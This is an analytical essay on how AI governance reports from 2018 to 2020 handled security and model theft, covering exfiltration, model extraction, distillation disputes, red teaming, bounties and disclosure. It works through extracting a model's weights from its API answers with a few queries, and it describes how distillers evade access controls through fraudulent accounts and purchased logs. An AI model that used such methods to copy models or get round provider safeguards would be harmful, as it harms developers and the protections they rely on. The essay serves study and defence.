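# Security and model theft in AI governance reports, 2018 to 2020

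## The three documents and what they meant by security

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety, a related technical field, studies how to build systems that do what their designers intend. Governance was a young field in 2018, and much of its researchers' thinking about security at the time appears in three long documents that a small, overlapping group of people wrote between February 2018 and April 2020. The group urged AI developers to adopt the habits of computer security, but wrote little about one of its most basic jobs, stopping thieves from copying valuable files.

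In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the Malicious Use report), Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI against people, and what might stop them. Six months later, in *AI Governance* (the research agenda), Dafoe (2018) set out the questions he thought the new field should work on. In April 2020, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (the verifiable-claims report), Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) collected ways for AI developers to support their promises with evidence that outsiders can check.

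### Who wrote them, and for whom

The Malicious Use report began at a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, chaired it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The 36 listed participants included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft Research. They met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, they spent the first afternoon discussing possible attacks, then possible defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable, and the vote set the focus of the writing.

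Brundage and colleagues published the report on 21 February 2018. Of the 26 authors, eleven worked at the two institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, three at OpenAI, and two at Endgame, a computer security company. They wrote it for AI researchers and companies, as well as legislators, civil servants, regulators, security researchers and educators.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, wrote most of the research agenda, with contributions and comments from many colleagues. He finished a first draft in July 2017 and version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He meant it to orient people entering the field, and he wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme risks, many of them in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. His four sources of catastrophe are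 totalitarianism that AI makes hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. Where Dafoe gives security its own section heading, he means international security, which covers states, arms and races to build advanced AI first.

The verifiable-claims report has 59 authors from 30 institutions, and it too started with a workshop, in San Francisco in April 2019. The original subject was trust in AI development as a whole, but Brundage and colleagues narrowed it to verifiable claims while writing, partly because reviewers pushed back and partly to stay within what they knew. A verifiable claim is a statement precise enough to be false, for which someone can produce evidence. They wanted developers to be able to make such claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems,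 and users, policymakers and civil society to be able to demand them. Their ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware.

Many of the same people worked on the three documents. Ten of the 26 people who wrote the Malicious Use report also signed the verifiable-claims report. Dafoe is an author of all three, and in the research agenda he thanks seven of his Malicious Use co-authors. Ten people attended both workshops. Several had changed employers in between. Brundage had gone from Oxford to OpenAI, and Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn had moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

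When all three documents favour a practice, this mostly shows that one circle of people held the same view over two years. A gap common to all three may likewise reflect that circle's habits rather than those of everyone who worked on AI at the time. The long author lists are little evidence of wider agreement. The 2020 report states that, apart from the five lead authors, being listed as an author does not imply support for every part, and the 2018 report acknowledges many disagreements among its authors.

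### The scope and advice of the Malicious Use report

Brundage and colleagues limited their 2018 report to technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They considered only deliberate harm, in which someone uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. They excluded harms that nobody intends, such as mass unemployment or a race in which competing developers skimp on safety to stay ahead, though they called such threats real and urgent.

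The exclusion of races leaves the theft of AI systems only partly within scope. Theft by a criminal who wants to misuse a model is clearly covered. A rival who steals a model to catch up also acts on purpose, but much of the danger then comes from the race that follows, which is excluded. Dafoe, by contrast, put races near the centre of his agenda.

Within these limits the authors sorted threats into digital, physical and political security (hacking, drone attacks and propaganda are typical cases) and made four high-level recommendations:

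1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that people can put it to good or harmful ends. They should let this influence what they work on, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The AI community should look for best practices in fields with more mature ways of handling dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them where they fit.
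4. It should bring more kinds of people into the discussion, including civil society, national security experts, businesses, ethicists and the general public.

Most of the later borrowing follows from the third recommendation. Computer security is a natural place to look because knowledge of a hole in a program is dual-use, helping the vendor repair the program and an attacker break in. Security researchers have had to develop customs for handling such knowledge. They commonly tell the vendor privately first, and some vendors pay them for it. AI researchers who discover that a system is easy to fool, or that a new technique would help forgers, are in much the same position. The Oxford participants singled out red teaming, in which an organisation plans attacks on its own systems to find weak points before an enemy does, as clearly worth importing.

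Besides computer security, Brundage and colleagues looked to biology as a model, pointing to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They also thought some precedents were worth avoiding. Governments had tried to control cryptography through export rules, with poor results, and they noted that AI shares some of cryptography's awkward features: it consists of algorithms, runs on general-purpose machines, and has many legitimate uses. It is also unclear how far computer security practices apply to AI. Disclosing a flaw privately makes sense when the vendor can fix it, but they asked, without answering, what would count as a patch for an AI system.

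After its recommendations, the report lists four priority areas for research. The first, on learning from the cybersecurity community, has six items: red teaming, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property), confidential disclosure of flaws, forecasts of how AI will help attackers, security testing tools, and secure hardware. Most of these are ways to find, rule out or report flaws. The area on openness covers whether researchers should assess risks before publishing, or give people access to a capability without handing over the system behind it. The other two cover a culture of responsibility among researchers (ethics education, standards, protection for whistleblowers) and technical and legal measures such as privacy protection and the monitoring of computing hardware.

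Nearly all of this takes the form of questions. Of its six items on cybersecurity, the report presents only red teaming as something developers should do. The other five ask whether, how or to what extent something might work, and a long appendix adds dozens more questions. For example, the report asks whether hardware could prevent a model from being copied, but it doesn't advise anyone to build such hardware. It explains that the goal was to draw attention to ideas rather than make specific proposals that might not be viable. That seems a fair choice for an exploratory text, but it makes the report hard to credit or blame for what came later.

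### Four things called security

The word "security" covers at least four different tasks in these documents, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

The Malicious Use report takes its title from the task of protecting people from those who misuse AI. For instance, researchers at the security company ZeroFox showed that a fully automated program could write tweets tailored to each target's interests and get a high rate of clicks on a link that might have been malicious. Spear phishing, or fraud by personalised message, used to require skilled labour for every victim, which limited the number of victims. In such an attack, the AI system works as intended, but the person using it means to do harm.

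Protecting AI systems from manipulation is a separate problem, in which the system is the target of the attack. An attacker can change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misidentifies the sign, though a person would still recognize it. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. An attacker can also poison the training data by adding examples that teach the system to make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues stress that these weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs. The program runs exactly as written, and the fault lies in what the system has learned.

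Security in the 2018 report also includes control over what researchers publish. Its example is software that imitates a person's voice, which a start-up named Lyrebird was about to offer as a service. Fraudsters could use it to impersonate a relative or a politician, so full publication might be too risky, although security researchers could also learn from an open version. Researchers can release a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, the source code, or a trained system with tutorials, and each step lowers the skill and computing power that others need to reproduce the result. Each step also helps honest users, so the report argues that any retreat from openness should be explained publicly.

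The most important task for what follows is protecting AI assets (the trained model, the code and the data) from theft. For example, an intruder might steal an algorithm for analysing satellite images. In computer security, this is a loss of confidentiality, whereas the altered stop sign is an attack on integrity, meaning whether people can rely on a system's behaviour. Neither kind of protection guarantees the other. A model that is very hard to fool may still be easy to steal if it sits on a badly protected server.

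Theft is also closely tied to publication and misuse. If a developer publishes a model in full, nobody needs to steal it. If the developer withholds it because it could be dangerous if misused, withholding works only as well as the developer's security, and a thief may infer from the decision that the model is worth having. Good security against theft also does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model through authorized access.

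### Weights, exfiltration and extraction

A thief of a modern AI system would most want its weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs example after example through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs are good enough. The finished weights are files on a disk. Anyone who has them, along with the code that sets the order of the arithmetic, can run the model without having to train it. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that training takes more computing power than running the finished system.

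One of the two ways to steal a model is exfiltration, which means copying its files out of the owner's systems, either by breaking in or with an insider's help. In one of the Malicious Use report's invented scenarios, hackers exfiltrate a robot operator's username and password. Exfiltrating a model is the same act with more data, and the thief gets an exact copy.

Model extraction reconstructs a model from its answers, without taking its files. Many companies let customers send questions to a model over the internet and return only the answers. Suppose a simple service takes two numbers, x and z, and returns y = ax + bz + c, keeping a, b and c secret. A customer who sends x = 0 and z = 0 gets c. Sending x = 1 and z = 0 gives a + c, and sending x = 0 and z = 1 gives b + c. Subtracting c from the second and third answers gives a and b, so the customer can recover the whole model with three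 queries.

Real networks are nonlinear and may have millions of weights or more, so an attacker will often settle for an imitation. They collect many questions and the network's answers, then train their own model to give the same answers. The copy may be worse than the original on kinds of questions the attacker did not collect.

Defences against the theft of a model's files hardly overlap with defences against extraction. Encrypting the files and vetting staff do nothing against extraction, because the extractor does not access the files. Limiting the number of queries slows an extractor down but does not stop an employee from stealing the disk.

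## What the Malicious Use report said about stolen models

The Malicious Use report has no section on the theft of trained models. Brundage and colleagues mentioned the subject in eight places across about a hundred pages, usually while discussing another topic. The table lists the passages in order.

| Passage | What the attacker gets | Who the attacker is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for digital security | The parameters of a remote AI system, inferred from its answers | Not stated | None at that point |
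| Physical security, on software for robots | Large trained classification systems in big companies' clouds | "Malicious actors" | A possible "point of control", left to later chapters |
| First priority area for research | "Algorithms and/or trained models" | Anyone whose attack succeeds | A general call for cybersecurity |
| Strategic analysis | Code | "Sufficiently motivated and well resourced actors" | None against them, some against weaker actors |
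| Appendix, security tools | A model, by remote extraction | Not stated | Software that detects the attempt |
| Appendix, secure hardware | A trained model copied off a chip | Not stated | Chips that prevent copying, as an idea to study |
| Appendix, central access | The technology behind a service | "Bad actors" who send queries | Research questions |
| Appendix, insiders at central providers | Use of the system for harm | Staff, with or without their employer's blessing | None |

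The Malicious Use report discusses models held on company servers in its chapter on physical attacks. Much of the software that an attacker needs to steer a drone is free to download, but Brundage and colleagues note an exception for the large classification systems that big companies train at great expense and run on their own servers. These "may be tempting for malicious actors to build from". The passage contains the report's strongest economic motive for theft, which is that somebody else has already paid for the training. It doesn't explain how an attacker would get at such a model. He could break in and copy the files, reconstruct the model from its answers, or open an account and pay. A cross-reference leads to the chapters on remedies, where the closest match is central access, a service that people can use without receiving the model. That helps against customers who misuse the service,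 but much less against someone who breaks in.

The Malicious Use report acknowledges theft most plainly at the start of its research area on cybersecurity, where it says that a successful attack can give access to algorithms or trained models. It gives as examples the theft of facial recognition datasets and the "compromise" of an algorithm that analyses satellite imagery. Neither example clearly involves model weights, and "compromise" may mean tampering with the algorithm rather than copying it. The report says cybersecurity "must be a major and ongoing priority" and recommends that developers adopt best practices from that field wherever they apply. Read generously, this includes all the standard protections against file theft. But of the six topics listed under the research area, only the one on secure hardware mentions copying, and it does so in a question.

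The Malicious Use report warns that insiders could misuse AI systems, but does not mention that an employee could leave with a copy of a model. If a few organisations run the most capable systems for everyone else, their staff are well placed to abuse them, for example by planting a hidden backdoor in a model. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, though the report set it aside as a systemic problem outside its scope.

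The conclusion, where Brundage and colleagues look further ahead, has a similar omission. They imagine powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, and suppose that someone might give such a system dangerous goals by hacking it or by developing one from scratch. They don't say that someone could do this just as well by stealing a finished system and running it elsewhere, though "hacking" may loosely include that.

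The Malicious Use report covers extraction in more detail than the copying of stored weights. It gives a scenario for extraction, proposes a tool, warns that extraction could undermine central access, and asks how well it works in different contexts. Its only material relevant to copying is a brief acknowledgement, the general call for cybersecurity and the idea about chips. Brundage and colleagues do not suggest encrypting stored models, restricting which employees can read the files, or raising an alarm when a very large file leaves the network. Their proposal for sharing risky results among trusted organisations makes "effective information security" a condition of joining. So they saw that results could be stolen from a recipient, but they did not specify what adequate protection would involve.

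The Malicious Use report says more about protecting training data than about protecting models. An outsider can sometimes use a model's answers to work out what its training data contained, and the appendix discusses two technical defences for private data at some length. Differential privacy adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. The report also asks whether limits on queries would prevent leaks of training data. It doesn't mention model extraction in that question, though query limits are also relevant to it.

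### Recovering a model from its answers

Extraction was a sensible choice for a scenario because researchers had already demonstrated it. Extracting a logistic model, one of the simplest models that return a probability, takes arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

Suppose a lender's service takes two facts about an applicant, x₁ and x₂, and returns the probability p that the applicant will repay. It computes a score, s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and converts the score to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights are 2 and −1, and the intercept is 0.5. The attacker knows the form of the model but not the weights or the intercept.

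The formula that produces the probability also runs backwards. Given p, the attacker computes s = ln(p/(1 − p)) and has the score. The rest works as it did for the simple linear service, with the same three queries:

1. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the service returns 0.622459. The score is 0.5, which is the intercept.
2. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it returns 0.924142. The score is 2.5, and subtracting the intercept leaves the first weight, 2.
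3. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it returns 0.377541. The score is −0.5, and subtracting the intercept leaves the second weight, −1.

The attacker now has the lender's model and can run it for free. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough. The inputs do not have to be zeros and ones, since random values almost always give equations with a single solution.

How well the attack works depends on how many digits the service returns. If the lender rounds to two decimal places, the same three queries give 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49, which is close but no longer exact. If it returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to search for the points where the answer flips, which are x₂ = 0.5 when x₁ is held at 0, and x₁ = −0.25 when x₂ is held at 0. Finding both points to about a millionth by repeatedly halving the interval takes about 40 queries instead of three. Even then the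 attacker learns only the ratios between the three numbers, because a model with weights 4 and −2 and intercept 1 would give the same yes or no every time. The ratios are enough for someone who only wants the lender's decisions.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that attacks of this kind worked on commercial services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML let customers upload data, train a model on the company's servers, query it and, in some cases, charge other people for queries. All four returned high-precision probabilities with each answer. The attacker in the study could send queries and read the replies, but had no prior knowledge of the model's parameters or training data. The researchers judged success by comparing the copy's answers with the original's on test data and on inputs drawn at random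 from the full range of possible inputs.

On two of the services they obtained copies that agreed with the original on every input they tested:

| Service and model | Dataset | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

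The attacks spent most of their time waiting for the servers to reply. Tramèr and colleagues give BigML's lowest charge as 10 cents to 5 dollars per thousand queries, depending on the subscription. At that rate, the longest of these attacks would cost only between 40 cents and about 20 dollars.

Decision trees needed a different method because they have no equation to solve. A tree sorts each input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point. The confidence value it returns depends on the training examples that reached the same end point, so the value often identifies that point. An attacker can map the tree by changing the inputs and watching when the value changes.

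The obvious defence, withholding the probabilities, made theft harder but did not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues found attacks that used only the final labels and still matched the original on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs for several types of model. For some of these types, the attacker needed up to 100 times as many queries as with probabilities.

The researchers stole only small models that they had trained in their own accounts, and they informed the affected companies in February 2016. Recovering a few hundred numbers exactly is little evidence about whether someone could steal a network with billions of weights. The researchers considered thieves who want to avoid paying for queries, learn something about the training data, or evade a spam or fraud filter, but not a rival company that wants the whole capability for its own product.

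Still, this was solid evidence for what the Malicious Use report described, and other researchers knew of it. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarised the attacks seven months before the report came out. Brundage and colleagues cite two later papers on extraction instead of this one, but the omission hardly matters because their one-line scenario describes the attack correctly. By the time *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* came out in 2020, others had also stolen a model's architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training starts.

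### From exact copies to imitation

The dispute over extraction in 2025 and 2026 is about one model imitating another. Training a model on another's answers is usually called distillation, and the model being trained is the student. The student picks up the other model's behaviour, but it has its own weights and may have a quite different design.

Distillation began as an ordinary engineering technique. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces it to work by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2006, and gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that was 40 per cent smaller than its teacher model and kept 97 per cent of the teacher's performance. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was publishing instructions for developers to distil its models through its own service. Attitudes changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that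 behaved much like OpenAI's o1.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed accusation up to that point. It alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Techzine puts at 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts.

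Those figures work out to an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account in the first case and 1,150 in the second, both fewer than the 1,485 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed for the larger of their two Amazon models. A cap on queries per customer low enough to stop this would also restrict many honest customers. Instead, the provider has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together, which is a task for detection tools of the kind that the 2018 report proposed.

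Other routes are even harder to monitor. In a February 2026 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese firms were getting round its access restrictions through "third-party routers". According to the letter, they had moved on from copying a model's written-out reasoning to longer procedures that generate artificial training data, clean it and then train on preferences between answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* adds that some buyers purchase logs of conversations other people have had through legitimate accounts. The provider then has no suspicious customer to detect.

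These accusations all come from companies with a commercial interest, and China has rejected them. The number of conversations also doesn't measure what a student model learned from them, and Techzine doubts that the Alibaba campaign necessarily succeeded. It is also hard to say where theft begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects when competitors use it in violation of the terms of service. Computer Weekly reports critics' reply that the American companies have themselves been widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware relays a claim of distillation in the other direction, that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for one of its own.

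Like the 2016 defence, the newest ones make each answer less informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show a model's full reasoning, which is more useful to a student model than the bare answer. Anthropic (2026), in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, claims early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Deccan Chronicle (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model writes out its thinking. This is also a cut of 90 to 99 per cent. These reductions are large if they hold up, but they are the company's own measurements of attacks it managed to detect or estimate, and it could easily miss purchased logs.

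### Does espionage make protection pointless?

Near the end of the Malicious Use report, Brundage and colleagues consider whether keeping AI code from spreading could prevent its misuse. They think this is unlikely to succeed fully on its own, because some people will not comply and well-resourced actors "can use espionage to obtain such code". Intelligence services are the obvious example, though the report doesn't name states here.

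In this sentence, the Malicious Use report claims only that restriction will not be completely effective as the sole measure, which is true of nearly every security measure. Even if the most dangerous adversaries will get the code anyway, it doesn't follow that protection isn't worth recommending. That conclusion would also require assuming that partial success is worthless, or that the thieves nobody can stop are the only ones who matter.

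Suppose ten groups want to steal a model, and two are intelligence services that will succeed whatever the owner does. Security that stops the other eight leaves two thieves instead of ten. The gain is small if the intelligence services would do most of the damage, and it may shrink if they pass on or leak the model, since the other eight could then get it anyway. A government that steals a model to use it has some reason to keep it to itself, whereas a criminal may well sell it, so it seems plausible that stopping the weaker thieves also limits further spread. This is a guess, though, and the report has no evidence either way.

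Delaying a theft also has some value. Even a capable intelligence service needs time and people for a difficult break-in, and if models improve quickly, a copy that arrives a year late is worth less.

The sentence is about code rather than trained weights. Elsewhere in the report, Brundage and colleagues observe that other people reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, so keeping an algorithm secret may achieve very little. Stealing weights, however, spares a thief the cost of training. Given the report's remark about expensive systems in company clouds, the case for guarding a trained model is therefore stronger than the case for guarding the code that produced it. A rich state could train its own model, so the difference matters most for thieves who could not.

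Directly after the sentence on espionage, Brundage and colleagues write that society can probably still reduce the risk from less capable actors by combining more secure systems, responsible disclosure of dangerous developments, and greater awareness of threats among policymakers. They had recently seen an example of this when people began using face-swapping software in late 2017 to make fake pornographic videos, and Reddit and other websites cracked down on the technique. The crackdown did not fully work, but Brundage and colleagues thought it had probably slowed the tool's spread "at least amongst less sophisticated actors".

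If an incomplete barrier was worth having there, one around a company's model files seems worth having too. "Making systems more secure" is broad enough to include such a barrier, but the Malicious Use report never says that it does. The espionage sentence is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone. A developer who withholds a dangerous model should allow for a few governments having it anyway, and the people it could harm need defences that work in that case too.

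## Red teaming, bounties and disclosure of vulnerabilities

A developer who wants to prevent model theft first has to find the vulnerabilities a thief could exploit. Computer security has three established practices for this: red teaming, paying outsiders who report flaws (bounties), and reporting flaws privately before publishing them (responsible disclosure). The Malicious Use report and the verifiable-claims report both discuss all three. Any of them could help protect trained models, but the two reports focus mostly on other uses.

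### Red teaming

A red team, made up of security experts or the organisation's own staff, might send employees fake emails to get a password, use the password to enter the network, and see how far the team can get before anyone notices. Sometimes a "blue team" tries to stop the attack. Both teams keep to limits that prevent lasting damage, and afterwards the organisation fixes the weaknesses the red team found.

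Brundage and colleagues defined red teaming in 2018 as attacks on an organisation's "systems and practices". They wanted AI developers to use it extensively, above all for critical systems, to find security vulnerabilities and safety problems. But the two uses they highlighted in their appendix have little to do with breaking into a developer's network.

The first was to find out how much AI helps hackers and defenders. Many of the attacks they feared were still hypothetical, and a realistic exercise could show how much skill an attacker would need. Their model was the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams built programs that attacked other systems while defending themselves. They suggested including a wider range of attacks, such as social engineering (tricking people into letting an attacker in).

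The second was adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit what a model has learned. By 2018 there were many theoretical papers on this, but systematic testing of real systems had only just begun. Brundage and colleagues saw the start of a shared effort in CleverHans, an open library of benchmarks and models, and in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They also asked whether red teams could find most serious vulnerabilities, or whether AI systems have too many points of attack for that.

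In 2020, Brundage and colleagues reported that a growing number of industry labs had red teams, though few developers knew much about threat modelling or adversarial machine learning. They recommended that organisations developing AI run red teaming exercises and share their methods and tools. They also proposed a community of AI red teamers from different organisations, which would publish good practice, study cases together and share the cost so that smaller firms could benefit. They noted that companies in competitive fields such as self-driving cars have much they want to keep secret, even though they could learn a lot from one another. They also warned that if everyone tests in the same way, everyone may miss the same flaws and feel safer than they should.

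By then, "red teaming" could mean two very different exercises. In one, a company might have ten people spend a month asking a new chatbot for help with fraud or weapons, then train the chatbot to refuse the requests that worked. Even excellent findings from this exercise would not show whether an intruder could copy the chatbot's weights. In the other exercise, which is the original sense of the term, a red team would attack the company. Even if the chatbot refused every harmful request, the team could still succeed by stealing an engineer's password, finding a badly protected storage server, and moving a file as large as the weights out of the network without setting off an alarm.

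The 2018 definition describes the second exercise, but one of the report's two chosen uses, adversarial machine learning, is closer to the first. The 2020 definition covers flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", and Brundage and colleagues noted that red teaming helps organisations discover their own weaknesses as well as those of their AI systems. But their recommendation concerns the risks of "systems they develop", and they wrote in their summary that its purpose is to show that developers pay attention to misuse. Neither report's discussion of red teaming mentions weights as a target, so a developer could follow either report with or without testing how well it guards its weights.

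### Bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty announces which systems outsiders may test, which flaws count and roughly what it pays for each level of severity. Someone who finds a flaw reports it, and the company checks the report, pays the finder and fixes the flaw. The bounty is partly an incentive to report the flaw to the company rather than publish it at once or sell it to someone who wants to use it.

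In 2018, under the heading "AI-Specific Exploit Bounties", Brundage and colleagues asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, and whether people should expect or encourage AI vendors to offer bounties for AI-specific exploits. They also asked whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay for bounties where no vendor would, for instance when the flaw is in a free machine learning framework written by academics.

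By 2020 the questions had become a recommendation that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. They cited Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who had found racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients, and consumers who had taken their complaints to the press or social media. With a bounty, people might go to the company first. A safety bounty could test a developer's claim that a model works under conditions unlike those in its training data.

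They left much of the design open, including how to set payments, judge submissions and avoid perverse incentives. They warned that a badly specified bounty could draw talented people into the wrong work.

Between the two reports, the proposed bounties also shifted from AI-specific exploits to bias and safety flaws. A bounty for exploits would naturally cover a working method of model extraction, whereas one for bias and safety would not. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues called bias and safety a starting point and mentioned security as another property for which people could explore bounties, so they had not ruled out covering extraction. But the proposal had moved further from model theft as it became more practical.

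### Responsible disclosure

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the affected parties don't know about, so they have had zero days to prepare for an attack that uses it. Researchers who report one privately commonly give the vendor a fixed period to repair it before they publish, because a vendor without a deadline might do nothing. Security researchers disagree about the details of this practice, but most know roughly what to expect of one another.

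Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 whether AI needed a similar norm and, if so, whom researchers should notify, how much notice they should give, and what institutions should do to make sure that someone acts on the reports. They also raised the possibility that everyone should presume AI systems are vulnerable until someone proves them secure, in which case researchers may not need to report new weaknesses privately.

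In 2020, Brundage and colleagues observed that the AI community still had no disclosure norms comparable to those for zero-day vulnerabilities. They did not give disclosure its own recommendation, but listed timely disclosure among the issues that anyone setting up a bounty would have to settle. They treated the sharing of AI incidents as a related but distinct practice.

| Practice | February 2018 | April 2020 | Whom or what it mainly protects |
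|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A priority for AI developers, with open questions about how to do it | Organisations developing AI should run exercises and share methods | People whom misuse or failures could harm; model files only if the team attacks the developer's own network |
| Bounties | Three questions, about exploits specific to AI | AI developers should pilot bounties for bias and safety | People whom a biased or unsafe system could harm |
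| Disclosure | Questions about whether AI needs a norm, and which one | An issue to settle when setting up a bounty | People who rely on the flawed system while its owner works on a repair |

### Does the analogy with software hold?

The case for borrowing these practices rests on three premises, which are scattered across the two reports:

1. AI systems have flaws, as other software does.
2. Outsiders find flaws that the owners miss.
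3. A confidential report gives the owner time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it.

If all three are true, it seems sensible for AI developers to adopt the norms of computer security.

The first premise is true, but "flaw" is less clearly defined in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, April 2023) summarised a workshop held in July 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme. Participants from industry, universities, law and government described how AI vulnerabilities differ from those in conventional software. AI vulnerabilities, they said, usually arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training is complete. They may also come and go, because some organisations constantly retrain their models on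 new data.

It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues define one as a set of conditions that lets somebody violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An input designed to fool a face recognition system looks like an attack, but people sometimes wear sunglasses to avoid being recognised by such a system, and few would call this hacking. A bounty programme has to define a vulnerability before it can decide whom to pay.

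There is good evidence for the second premise. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, thousands of organisations run disclosure or bounty programmes for ordinary software and together pay millions in rewards every year. For AI, the evidence includes work by Obermeyer and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues. Tramèr's group extracted models from commercial services as outside customers, then told the companies.

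But few outsiders may have the right skills. Brundage and colleagues worried in 2020 that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. Musser and colleagues cited an estimate that adversarial machine learning made up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research. Much of that work assumed attackers with unrealistic powers, such as the ability to change individual pixels in a system's input images. Musser and colleagues also warned companies against simply handing AI vulnerabilities to their existing security teams, who may lack the expertise to assess them.

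The vulnerabilities outsiders can find also depend on their access. Anyone with an account can try to extract a model from its answers, but only insiders and people the company has given access can notice that too many employees can read the weights. Public bounties are therefore likely to do more to prevent extraction than to prevent theft by staff.

The third premise is the weakest. A software vendor can often rewrite a faulty line of code and send out an update. Musser and colleagues explain that fixing an AI model may instead require retraining it, which can be very expensive and can make it perform worse on ordinary inputs. Sometimes no repair is feasible. They give the example of standard tools that prepare images for a model. Many of these tools default to a method that an attacker can exploit, though safer methods exist. A model trained on images prepared in one way can't easily switch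 to images prepared in another, so fixing the problem after training takes much more work than changing a setting.

The value of confidential reporting depends on whether the flaw gets repaired, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a flaw on their own. If the researcher keeps quiet for three months while the owner repairs it, the chance that attackers find it first is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³), and after that the flaw is gone. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers have those three months to use it. If there is no repair, keeping quiet only postpones the problem, and users don't know to be careful in the meantime. The delay may still be worthwhile if the owner can use it to add a filter or take the feature offline.

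A researcher who finds a vulnerability may also not know whom to tell. A company may adapt somebody else's model and install slightly different versions on thousands of devices, and an attack or a fix that works on one version may not work on another. The researcher could notify the original developer, the company that adapted the model or the people who use the devices, but it might be that none of them can solve the whole problem. When the model is free to download, nobody knows who all of its users are.

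AI researchers had borrowed conclusions about publishing from the debate on software vulnerabilities, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued against assuming the same of AI research, because the balance depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible.

These objections are reasons not to copy the norms of computer security unchanged, but they are much weaker reasons not to adapt them. The workshop participants thought the differences were too small to justify separate procedures for AI. They expected many kinds of AI vulnerability to fit the existing ones, including the public catalogue of known flaws (CVE), the system for scoring their severity (CVSS) and the process for coordinating disclosure between researchers and vendors. But they expected developers to keep more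 systems running with known flaws and to concentrate on limiting the damage. Brundage and colleagues had allowed for this in 2020 by suggesting that a bounty might be worth paying even when no fix was ready, because an accurate warning is valuable to users. The workshop also gave some support to their interest in bias, as several participants thought that AI vulnerabilities are, in some important respects, more like algorithmic bias than like ordinary software flaws.

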